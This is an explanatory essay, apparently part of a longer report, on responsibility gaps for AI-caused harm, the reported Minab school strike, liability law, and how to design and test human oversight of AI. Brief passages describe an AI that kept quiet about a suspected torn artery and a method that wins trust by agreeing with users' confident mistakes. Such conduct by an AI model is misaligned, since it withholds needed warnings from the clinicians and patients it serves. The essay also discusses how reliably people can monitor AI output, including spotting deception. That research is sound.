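The most direct reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they can't predict how it will turn out. The owner of a dog that has bitten people doesn't know whom it will bite next, but is still to blame for letting it off the lead. Similarly, a hospital that knows its software misses one cancer in twenty, and uses it unsupervised anyway, can be asked to defend that choice. The error rates that Matthias dismisses are useful here because the hospital can use them to judge the risk it is taking.

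Gaps then remain only where the risk was reasonable, or where nobody could have foreseen that kind of harm. Such cases existed before AI. Matthias gives the example of a technician who loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. He worries that learning machines will make these cases much more common. Sparrow would also object that the risk-taker answers only for the decision to deploy the weapon, while the families of the dead soldiers want someone to answer for the decision to kill them.

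Daniel Tigard denies in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology creates a responsibility gap. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible process that involves more than finding a culprit. Philosophers distinguish between seeing an action as someone's own, asking for reasons, and imposing sanctions. People already adjust these responses in hard cases, such as when a young child causes harm. When an AI system causes harm, people can still demand an explanation from its builders and users, and they can restrict, correct or withdraw the system.

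This describes much of what happens after an accident quite well. It is less convincing as an answer to Sparrow, who wants someone to deserve the blame, because correcting a program isn't the same as finding someone who deserves blame. The two therefore partly disagree about what "responsibility" should cover.

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist but argues that some are welcome. In some choices, every option wrongs somebody. For example, a doctor may have one intensive care bed and two patients who will die without it. The doctor can pretend that the choice was easy, pass it to a colleague, or make it and live with the guilt. Each response does some harm. Handing the choice to a machine might reduce the total harm, because no person would have to bear responsibility for the choice, but only if people then resist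 looking for someone to blame.

Danaher's argument is strongest where careful people would disagree about the answer. A hospital whose software missed an obvious tumour can't use it as an excuse. Somebody also has to choose the rule the machine uses to pick a patient, and that person can be asked to defend it.

Others accept that there is a gap and try to fill it. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Because the person volunteers, this avoids some of the unfairness that troubled Sparrow. It might also make a general think harder before using the weapon. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't give anyone more control over the weapon, and a government could find someone willing to accept responsibility for almost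 anything.

### Could an AI be responsible?

Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), points out that people already hold some non-humans responsible. A company can do something that no single employee intended or fully understood, and courts and the public blame the company as well as its staff. List thinks an AI system might qualify in the same way. Three conditions, which he and Philip Pettit had earlier proposed for groups, are that the agent:

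1. faces a choice that matters morally
2. can understand the moral considerations and get the evidence it needs to judge the options
3. has the control needed to choose between them

An AI system that decides which scans a radiologist never sees arguably meets the first condition. The second is harder, because giving good moral advice, as some models do, doesn't show that a system reliably notices when a moral question has come up. The third condition requires that the system's moral judgments govern what it does. The model that noticed a possible torn artery, then decided not to question the clinician's diagnosis, shows how a system's actions can depart from its judgments. Whether current AI systems meet these conditions well enough is debatable, but none of the conditions requires a human body or brain.

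List's view conflicts with Sparrow's. If it makes sense to blame a company, which can't suffer, then suffering can't be necessary for responsibility. Sparrow could reply that a fine on a company hurts its owners and staff, while a fine on an AI system hurts nobody unless the system has money and cares about keeping it. Punishing an AI also requires deciding what to punish. If a developer runs a thousand copies of a model, retires it in March and trains a successor, it is unclear which of these should be punished for something that happened in February.

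These problems have partial solutions. The law could require insurance for AI systems, as it does for cars, so that victims would at least receive compensation. List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if developers have built them to function as moral agents, or if some arrangement transfers liability to a person or company. The second option is available now, while the first could let a company blame its product and keep the profits.

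### The moral crumple zone

People may also blame someone who doesn't deserve it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a human operator who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. This protects the system and the company behind it, just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

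One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at cruising altitude, stalled the aircraft. Much of the blame fell on them, although the automation had helped to make them poor at flying by hand, which they suddenly had to do.

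In a harder case, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself with an operator on board. US investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and the operator was looking at a phone. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. The operator was clearly at fault, not simply a powerless person taking the blame, but such lapses of attention are predictable, and the investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent them.

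Naming a human overseer doesn't by itself close a gap in responsibility. Imagine that software reads 1,000 scans a day and the hospital requires one radiologist to sign off on every result. If checking a scan properly takes three minutes, the radiologist can check 160 in an eight-hour day and has to sign the other 840 with little or no checking. The radiologist's name is on every result, but for most of them the radiologist has neither the control nor the knowledge that would make blame fair. The person who set the workload has much more of both.

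Sparrow described a related problem in 2007. A fighter pilot may rely on a computer to label nearby objects as friend or enemy. The pilot makes the final decision to fire, but if the label is wrong, it is unclear how much of that decision was the pilot's.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. US forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and recommending targets.

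In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gave an early account in which former officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed the analysts who had compiled the target lists. The school stood inside a compound of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and the analysts had missed new walls and a separate entrance. They had also missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. On this account, AI might have prevented the strike, since software can compare old and new satellite images or search the internet.

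Later reports attributed a larger role to AI. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on information from officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. Staff entered the outdated record into Maven, which recommended the site as a target for the first day. Some users had expected the software to flag old or contradictory records, though it isn't clear why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added features that look for such inconsistencies.

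CNN's sources described a different failure, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets did contain alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored the alerts to save time. The difference matters for the knowledge condition because officials who dismissed a warning knew about the risk. If staff instead wrongly assumed that the software would warn them, they didn't know, and the question is whether they should have known.

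| Who | What reports say | What would help settle their share of the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysts | Left the site listed as military for years. One noted changes in 2019, in a system not connected to the targeting database | Whose job it was to pass such notes on |
| Senior officials | Ignored warnings to recheck old records | Who saw the warnings and who overrode them |
| Staff using Maven | Trusted it to catch bad data | What their training and Palantir had told them |
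| Whoever cut the civilian harm teams | The team at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, fell from ten people to one, and nobody from these teams reviewed the site | Whether a full team would have reviewed it |
| Palantir | Supplied the software that recommended the site | What it had promised the software would do |
| The person who approved the strike | Almost nothing | What they saw, and how long they had |

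Claude's part is also unclear. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude doesn't create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final call. He may well be right, but we can conclude little about responsibility without knowing whether that person had a realistic chance of noticing the mistake.

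More than 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, and Maven had cut some work on target lists from hours to minutes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official, who warns that reviewers now have so little time per target that meaningful human control is hard to ensure.

People produced the wrong record, and several of them apparently had a chance to correct it, so this doesn't look like the gap Matthias described. Nobody has reported that Maven learned something unexpected or chose the school for reasons of its own. The case is closer to the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that each can blame another. Sparrow's fighter pilot partly fits, because officers relied on a computer's recommendation. Danaher's argument doesn't apply, because nobody who knew the building was a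 school would have found the choice difficult.

List's comparison with companies is the most useful here, if applied to the military instead of the software. An organisation can be responsible for how it arranges its databases, staffing and deadlines, even if no single officer did anything terrible. A UN fact-finding mission reasoned similarly in September. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, according to Human Rights Watch, a campaign group. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had failed in this duty and committed a war crime. Torpey quotes its view that the failure "went beyond mere negligence".

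There are people and organisations that could be held responsible for the Minab school strike, but none has accepted responsibility. Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck, yet the administration had not directly accepted blame. President Trump at first said that Iran had done it. O'Connor notes that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November. Secrecy has so far been the greatest obstacle to accountability for the strike, and a theory of AI agency would not remove it.

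If the findings appear and only the person who approved the target is punished, even though the organisation had removed the time and staff needed to check the target, that person will have been what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

### How the law assigns liability

Courts have generally held a person or company liable for what an AI system does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about discounts for bereaved travellers. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this, without having to decide whether a chatbot can deserve blame, and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

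The main legal routes differ in what a victim has to prove. Under negligence, the victim has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult if nobody can explain why a model went wrong. Under strict product liability, the victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anybody was careless.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, takes the second route and explicitly covers software. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning, and according to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should stay liable for the harm it causes. This comes close to a direct answer to Matthias, because it makes the manufacturer pay without disputing his moral argument. Manufacturers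 still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of knowledge at the time. Some harms from unpredictable AI may fall under this defence, although member states can limit it.

In the United States, liability depends mostly on state law, and courts are still working out when software counts as a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead after a teenager's suicide, but the ruling didn't decide whether the company was liable.

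A federal proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer and says most of its measures would take 18 months to start. As of 4 December, it was not law. It would apply most directly to cases such as an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer while doing something else, and much less obviously to a missile strike that an officer approved.

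These rules largely don't apply to war. In 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Relatives sued both the US government and the companies that had built the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both, because US law bars suits over combat in wartime. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting liability. The families of Minab would probably face the same obstacle in American courts, whether they sued the government or Palantir.

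### Whether responsibility is a reason to test the team

The need for someone to be responsible supports rules about who decides and who pays, and those rules can work without a person checking each case. An airline can be liable for its chatbot, and a hospital could accept liability for software that reads scans on its own. Those who see responsibility as a lasting human strength often conclude that a person should stay involved, and that evaluations should therefore include people, but the second conclusion doesn't follow from the first.

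In that arrangement, testing the software alone may be most useful, because an insurer could work out the compensation per scan from how often the software fails by itself. Suppose it reads 10,000 scans a year and causes five avoidable late diagnoses, each costing $400,000 in compensation. That is $2 million a year, or $200 a scan.

Responsibility does give a reason to evaluate the team when a particular person will be blamed for missing the machine's mistakes. Whether that is fair depends on how much control the person has, which a test can measure. A hospital could plant 50 known errors in its software's output and count how many its radiologists catch. If they catch 45 with three minutes per scan but only 10 with thirty seconds, a hospital that allows thirty seconds can't fairly blame a radiologist for missing an error. An army could run the same kind of test by planting outdated target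 records.

The usual team score doesn't show this, because a radiologist who approves everything without looking scores exactly as well as the software alone.

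## Dividing the work and designing human oversight

How many of an AI system's mistakes a person catches depends partly on how their employer divides the work. A hospital with software that reads mammograms has at least four options:

| Arrangement | What happens to a scan | Human advantage it relies on | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises, a person decides | The radiologist sees the scan and the software's suggestion, then writes the result | Noticing or knowing something the software misses | The radiologist follows bad advice or ignores good advice |
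| A person reviews every output | The software writes the result, which goes out once the radiologist approves it | Careful attention, and being able to answer for the result | The radiologist approves results without really looking |
| AI handles routine cases | The software settles scans with a clear score and passes the rest to the radiologist | Coping with unusual cases | The score is clear but wrong, so nobody looks |
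| Each does separate subtasks | The software measures a lump and compares it with old scans, and the radiologist examines the patient and recommends treatment | Being better at particular parts of the job | The division leaves out something important |

Many workplaces mix these. Experiments that divided the work between people and AI have had better results on average, but there are few of them.

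### When the AI advises

Advice can lead people to misjudge cases they would have got right alone. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
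|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions that the AI was simulated, so these figures don't apply directly to hospitals. Diagnostic Imaging adds that the researchers didn't test the radiologists without AI, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have got right alone.

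A small study published in July 2026 did make that comparison. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten professional mammogram readers reviewed a set of scans unaided, then reviewed them again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. Of the cancers the software missed, they found 71% unaided but only 39% with the software. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at these scans slightly less when using it.

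The same readers coped well with false alarms. They gave the all-clear on 39% of the healthy scans that the software had wrongly marked when they used the software, and on 21% without it. A missing mark may be more dangerous than a false one, at least for experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings cut the share of brain scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63% to 23%, but very experienced readers didn't change their ratings.

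A language model gives reasons along with its advice, which might help people spot mistakes or might make the mistakes more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of them did. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians. These physicians scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who got error-free advice.

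The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points across all six cases. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the difference on the three flawed ones was about 28 points. Because no group worked without AI, some of that difference reflects the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built and tested CORA, a language model that searches medical literature and cites what it finds. Forty-six physicians answered questions about skin conditions, saw CORA's answers with citations, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

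That is an augmentation of almost 12 points. But the physicians would have done better by copying CORA every time. The study's counts imply that CORA's own answer was right in 87.5% of these cases, so synergy was about −5 points.

Citations made the physicians more willing to accept CORA's answers, whether or not the answers were right. When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician's response depended on the citations:

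| The physician thought that | Kept their own right answer |
|---|---|
| No citation supported CORA's answer | 23 of 25 times (92%) |
| At least one citation supported it | 8 of 23 times (35%) |

The numbers are small, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its citations more generously. Still, developers often add citations so that users can check an AI's answers, and here wrong answers with apparently good citations were the hardest to reject.

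RSNA, a radiology society, lists remedies that Dratsch has suggested: showing how probable each output is, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Accountability can go wrong if it means blaming overseers who had no real chance of catching the mistake. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial of a remedy similar to the first. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians saw ChatGPT's recommendations, half of them wrong. Some also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. But the signal is also AI advice, so it would fail whenever the other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

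People could also form their own opinion before they see the AI's. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors improved whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. Neither order made doctors working with the AI clearly better than the AI alone.

People can also trust advice too little. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) assumes that people lose trust in an AI when it contradicts them on cases they feel confident about. Under this assumption, if the software disagrees with a radiologist on 20% of those cases, the radiologist follows its advice on only 80% of the cases where they feel unsure. The paper proposes switching between two AI models, one trained to agree with people where they are confident and the other trained to be accurate where they are unsure. In a test based on data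 about human accuracy and confidence, this raised team accuracy by up to 9% compared with an ordinary AI. However, the method maintains trust partly by agreeing with people's confident mistakes, which then go uncorrected.

### When a person reviews every output

A reviewer starts from a finished result and has to find a reason to change it. If nothing looks wrong, it is easiest to approve.

Checking software's output becomes harder to do well as the software improves. Suppose a radiologist takes three minutes to check a scan. If the software is wrong on 1 scan in 20, the radiologist will encounter an average of one error per hour. If it is wrong on 1 in 200, that drops to one every ten hours. A radiologist who has found nothing all day may reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time, and the next error will then get through.

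In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require, so the policies provide a false sense of security and can legitimise flawed systems. An agency can make a doubtful algorithm harder to object to by promising that a person will make the final decision. If the algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to stop it.

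Green instead wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works, before adopting one. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence.

This doesn't imply that employers should get rid of reviewers. Even a reviewer who catches only a fifth of the errors prevents some harm, as long as they don't introduce too many of their own. Green argues that the presence of a reviewer shouldn't count as a safeguard until somebody has shown how much the reviewer catches.

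### When the AI passes on the difficult cases

A hospital can save radiologists' time by having them concentrate on the scans most likely to need them. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) discusses MASAI, a large breast-screening trial. In one group, AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and helped them find cancers. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. The AI cut the reading workload by 44.3%, while the cancer detection rate stayed similar. A follow-up found that screening in the AI group was more sensitive (it caught a larger share of cancers), with no loss of specificity (the share of healthy women correctly given the all-clear).

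The trial is good evidence for that way of working. As Heydari notes, it doesn't show synergy, because nobody compared the combination with the software alone or a radiologist alone. A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial also doesn't show what would happen if the software cleared some scans by itself.

Suppose that 60 of 10,000 scans show cancer. The software clears 9,000 scans and passes the other 1,000, which include 54 of the cancers, to radiologists. Nobody will find the other six cancers until the patients develop symptoms or come back for their next screening, however good the radiologists are. Cancer is also nine times as common in the scans the radiologists now see, and *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* warns that this may unconsciously shift how readily they call a scan suspicious.

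AI developers face the same choice when they check their models' output. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini, each of which was either accurate or not. Their AI checker searched the web and rated each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of usable ratings that agreed with the most common one. If that share was 62% or less, the researchers used the majority vote of several people instead:

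| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 with low AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone (majority vote) | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate where the AI was unsure. Replacing the AI's answers on 280 of 1,918 sentences with answers that were 10.8 points more accurate raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points (280/1,918 × 10.8). The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

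Two follow-ups in 2026 tried this on a wider range of tasks, and it mostly stopped working. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested GPT-5-mini and over 420 people on general knowledge, long documents and spotting deception, among other tasks. Their combined answers scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone, which is far too small a difference for the study to detect reliably. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions.

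*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, published in October, found more room for improvement. People and Claude Sonnet were about equally accurate across 3,957 questions, at 62.5% and 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. On 12.7% of all the questions, people were right and Sonnet was wrong. Picking the partner with the correct answer whenever there was one would have scored 78.0%. The researchers tried several rules for picking between the partners in each of 260 set-ups. Even the rule that turned out best in each set-up scored, on average, 0.3 percentage points below the better partner.

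*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* attributes much of the difficulty to confidence scores. In random pairs of one question that Sonnet got right and one that it got wrong, Sonnet was more confident about the right one only 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On deception, Xu and colleagues found that their model's confidence was no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. If an AI is just as confident when it is wrong, a hospital or a developer can't use its confidence to decide which cases to pass on to a person.

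### What kind of help a reviewer needs

Jain and colleagues also tested nine ways of helping people with the sentences the AI was unsure about. These are the average scores of individual raters on the 280 low-confidence sentences:

| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% |
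| Those, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Below 61.5% |

Showing everything helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when the AI was wrong, so this had no clear benefit overall. Only the search results with quotes helped in one case without hurting in the other. Having the AI argue both sides made no clear difference, perhaps because people ignored the arguments.

When people with search results and quotes decided the low-confidence sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, up from 89.3% with unaided people. Some of this gain may be due to practice, because the assisted raters came from a pool that had been doing the task for longer. In a later round, unaided people had improved, and overall accuracy with them reached 90.3%. By then the quotes no longer helped, and showing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made people less accurate.

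Showing people several possible answers didn't solve the problem. Xu and colleagues gave people the AI's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%, but most of the gain came from questions the AI had got right. In the October study, people saw three answers in random order. In a lie-detection test, when the AI's top answer was wrong but another was right, people who chose one of the three picked the right one only 11% of the time.

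Average scores can hide this. With three answers to choose from, people's overall accuracy in the October study barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The people had become more like Sonnet, which made them less useful for checking it. (The researchers didn't design the comparison to prove that the help caused this.)

Help seems to work when it gives reviewers evidence to check a claim against, and to do harm when it gives them an answer to accept. Such evidence is easier to provide for fact-checking, where a quote from a reliable website may settle the matter, than for deciding whether an AI agent is hiding something.

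### When each partner does part of the task

Xu and colleagues also had the AI break each question into smaller ones, about nine on average. The AI answered those it was confident about and left the others, about a fifth, to people. It then combined all the answers. On hard questions, this raised accuracy by 10 points for fact-finding and 25 points for understanding long texts.

The model scored zero on deception. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be behaving suspiciously, the model produced subtasks about gardening. Nobody was asked whether the AI was deceiving anyone, so people couldn't use the ability they were there to provide. A hospital could make a similar mistake by dividing a diagnosis into measurements and assigning nobody to judge whether the patient seems ill.

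The October study tried to prevent this by having the AI explain how each subtask related to the overall aim. But a different problem appeared on one set of questions, where the AI had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of sharing the work. An employer who wants people to do part of a job therefore has to reserve that part for them, even when the AI could produce something plausible.

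### How an arrangement changes people over time

A division of work that suits people's abilities today may change those abilities. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI that helps to find adenomas at the end of 2021. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done *without* AI before and after that change. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. HMP Global Learning Network reports an interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall.

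Margondai and colleagues summarise the criticisms of the study. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study covered only 19 doctors and didn't report how long they spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is odd if the doctors had lost skill.

Differences between patients could matter a lot, since the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in people aged 60 or over. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for every difference. They told The Hospitalist that the fall was larger in centres that started with higher detection rates, and took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are affected. The larger fall could also be chance, because unusually high rates tend to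 drop back towards the average. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, mentions a prospective trial that found neither a loss of skill nor an improvement.

Evidence on whether other technologies erode skills is mixed. Margondai and colleagues report that pilots who rely on automation mostly keep their manual skills but get worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next, which are the skills an overseer needs. But reviews covering dozens of classroom studies found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Skill loss is therefore a reasonable worry about AI, but nobody has yet shown that it is a general effect.

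Heydari's framework, *adaptive complementarity*, is a way to take such changes into account when choosing an arrangement. It recommends switching to a new arrangement when

**Δ + γL > κ**

where Δ is the immediate gain, *L* is the difference in future value that results from how each arrangement changes people and AI, γ is a number below 1 that makes the future count for less, and κ is the cost of switching. Suppose that having software clear routine scans would save a hospital 100 hours of work this year, but radiologists would get out of practice and need 150 extra hours next year. With γ = 0.9, the total is 100 − 135 = −35 hours, so the hospital shouldn't switch even if switching is free. The difficult part in practice is estimating *L*.

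How an AI tool affects people can depend on details of its design. Heydari cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students practised with GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chat interface did better while they had it, but worse than other students after it was taken away. A version of the same model that acted as a tutor, with guidance from teachers, largely avoided this loss.

Heydari also distinguishes two reasons people may stop catching errors. They may have lost the ability through lack of practice, or they may still have it but no longer bother because the AI is nearly always right. Retraining helps with lost ability, while better incentives help with lost effort. An employer can tell which problem it has by testing people when they have a strong reason to try hard.

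To show how an organisation might adapt, Heydari simulated a process with three stages, each with an AI and a specialist. A case succeeds only if all three AIs' outputs are right after any correction. Each AI starts out 60% accurate, so without review only 0.6³, or 21.6%, of cases succeed. The specialists have time to review one output per round. A review may correct an error and may also improve the specialist and the AI. Choosing what to review based on how the AIs and specialists had developed produced 9.5% more than the best schedule fixed in advance. The simple rule of reviewing the least accurate AI, and breaking ties in favour of the specialist who is best at correcting errors, did almost as well.

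The simulation assumes that nobody forgets anything and that the organisation knows exactly how good everyone is. When Heydari switched off the AIs' ability to learn from corrections, adapting had almost no benefit. The simulation therefore supports directing scarce review time to where an AI can learn from it, but provides little evidence on how to prevent skill loss.

### What the law asks of human oversight

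Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for problems
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
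- stop the system

The measures must suit the level of risk, the system's autonomy and the context. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. If each person independently caught 40% of false matches, 36% would still get past both (0.6 × 0.6). The true figure would probably be higher, because both people see the same suggestion from the system. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

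These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts.

Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors an overseer catches. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds set in advance. A provider could include the overseer in those tests, but the Act doesn't require it. A regulator might argue that nobody can show that oversight is "effective" without such a test. Until one does, a provider may be able to comply with a good interface, clear instructions and a warning about automation bias. A warning may not help much, since the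 physicians in Pakistan did worse when the advice was wrong even after 20 hours of training.

The US rules for software that marks abnormalities on scans come closer, because makers must show that the people reading the scans perform better with it. That tests the reader and the software together, but readers can score well overall and still do poorly on the cases the software gets wrong. Airport security has a more direct precedent. X-ray machines can insert fake images of weapons into pictures of real luggage to check whether screeners notice them, and EU aviation rules set standards for doing this.

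### A test to run before deployment

A hospital could test its own arrangement in a similar way. Suppose its software is right on 95% of scans, and the hospital plans to have radiologists review every result.

1. The testers collect 1,000 old scans with known diagnoses. They include 950 that the software reads correctly and plant 50 that it gets wrong, made up of 25 missed cancers and 25 false alarms. These should be real mistakes by the software, since invented ones may be too easy to spot.
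2. Radiologists review the software's results with the time per scan that they will have in practice. They know that there are some errors, but not how many or where.
3. The same radiologists read the scans without the software, at least several weeks before or after. Half of them do this part first.
4. The testers compute the *catch rate*, which is the share of the software's errors that radiologists correct, and the *wrong override rate*, which is the share of its right answers that they change to wrong ones.

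If *e* is the software's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *w* the wrong override rate, the team's accuracy is

**T = (1 − e)(1 − w) + ec**

The results might look like this:

| Invented results | 3 minutes per scan | 30 seconds per scan |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers caught | 12 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| False alarms caught | 18 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 30% |
| Wrong overrides | 19 of 950 (2%) | 19 of 950 (2%) |
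| Team right | 961 | 946 |
| Software alone right | 950 | 950 |
| Radiologists alone right | 900 | 860 |
| Augmentation | +6.1 points | +8.6 points |
| Synergy | +1.1 points | −0.4 points |

With three minutes, reviewing adds 11 correct results per 1,000. With thirty seconds, the hospital would get more scans right by leaving the radiologists out, although augmentation looks better than before. The radiologists improve on the software only if

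**c > w(1 − e) / e**

which here is 0.02 × 0.95 / 0.05, or 38%. The lead of 11 scans is small enough to be chance, so the hospital should test more scans before relying on it.

The overall catch rate also doesn't show the more serious problem, which is that even with three minutes, the radiologists caught fewer than half of the cancers the software missed. Suppose they found 17 of those 25 when they read the scans alone. Then they missed five because the software didn't flag them, and the other eight were simply hard to see. The hospital might respond by lowering the software's threshold, since these radiologists are good at rejecting the extra false alarms. It could also have the radiologists record their own reading before they see the software's.

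For tasks with more than two possible answers, testers should check whether a person's wrong answer matches the AI's. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of breast imaging, counts a wrong answer as automation bias only if it matches the AI's.

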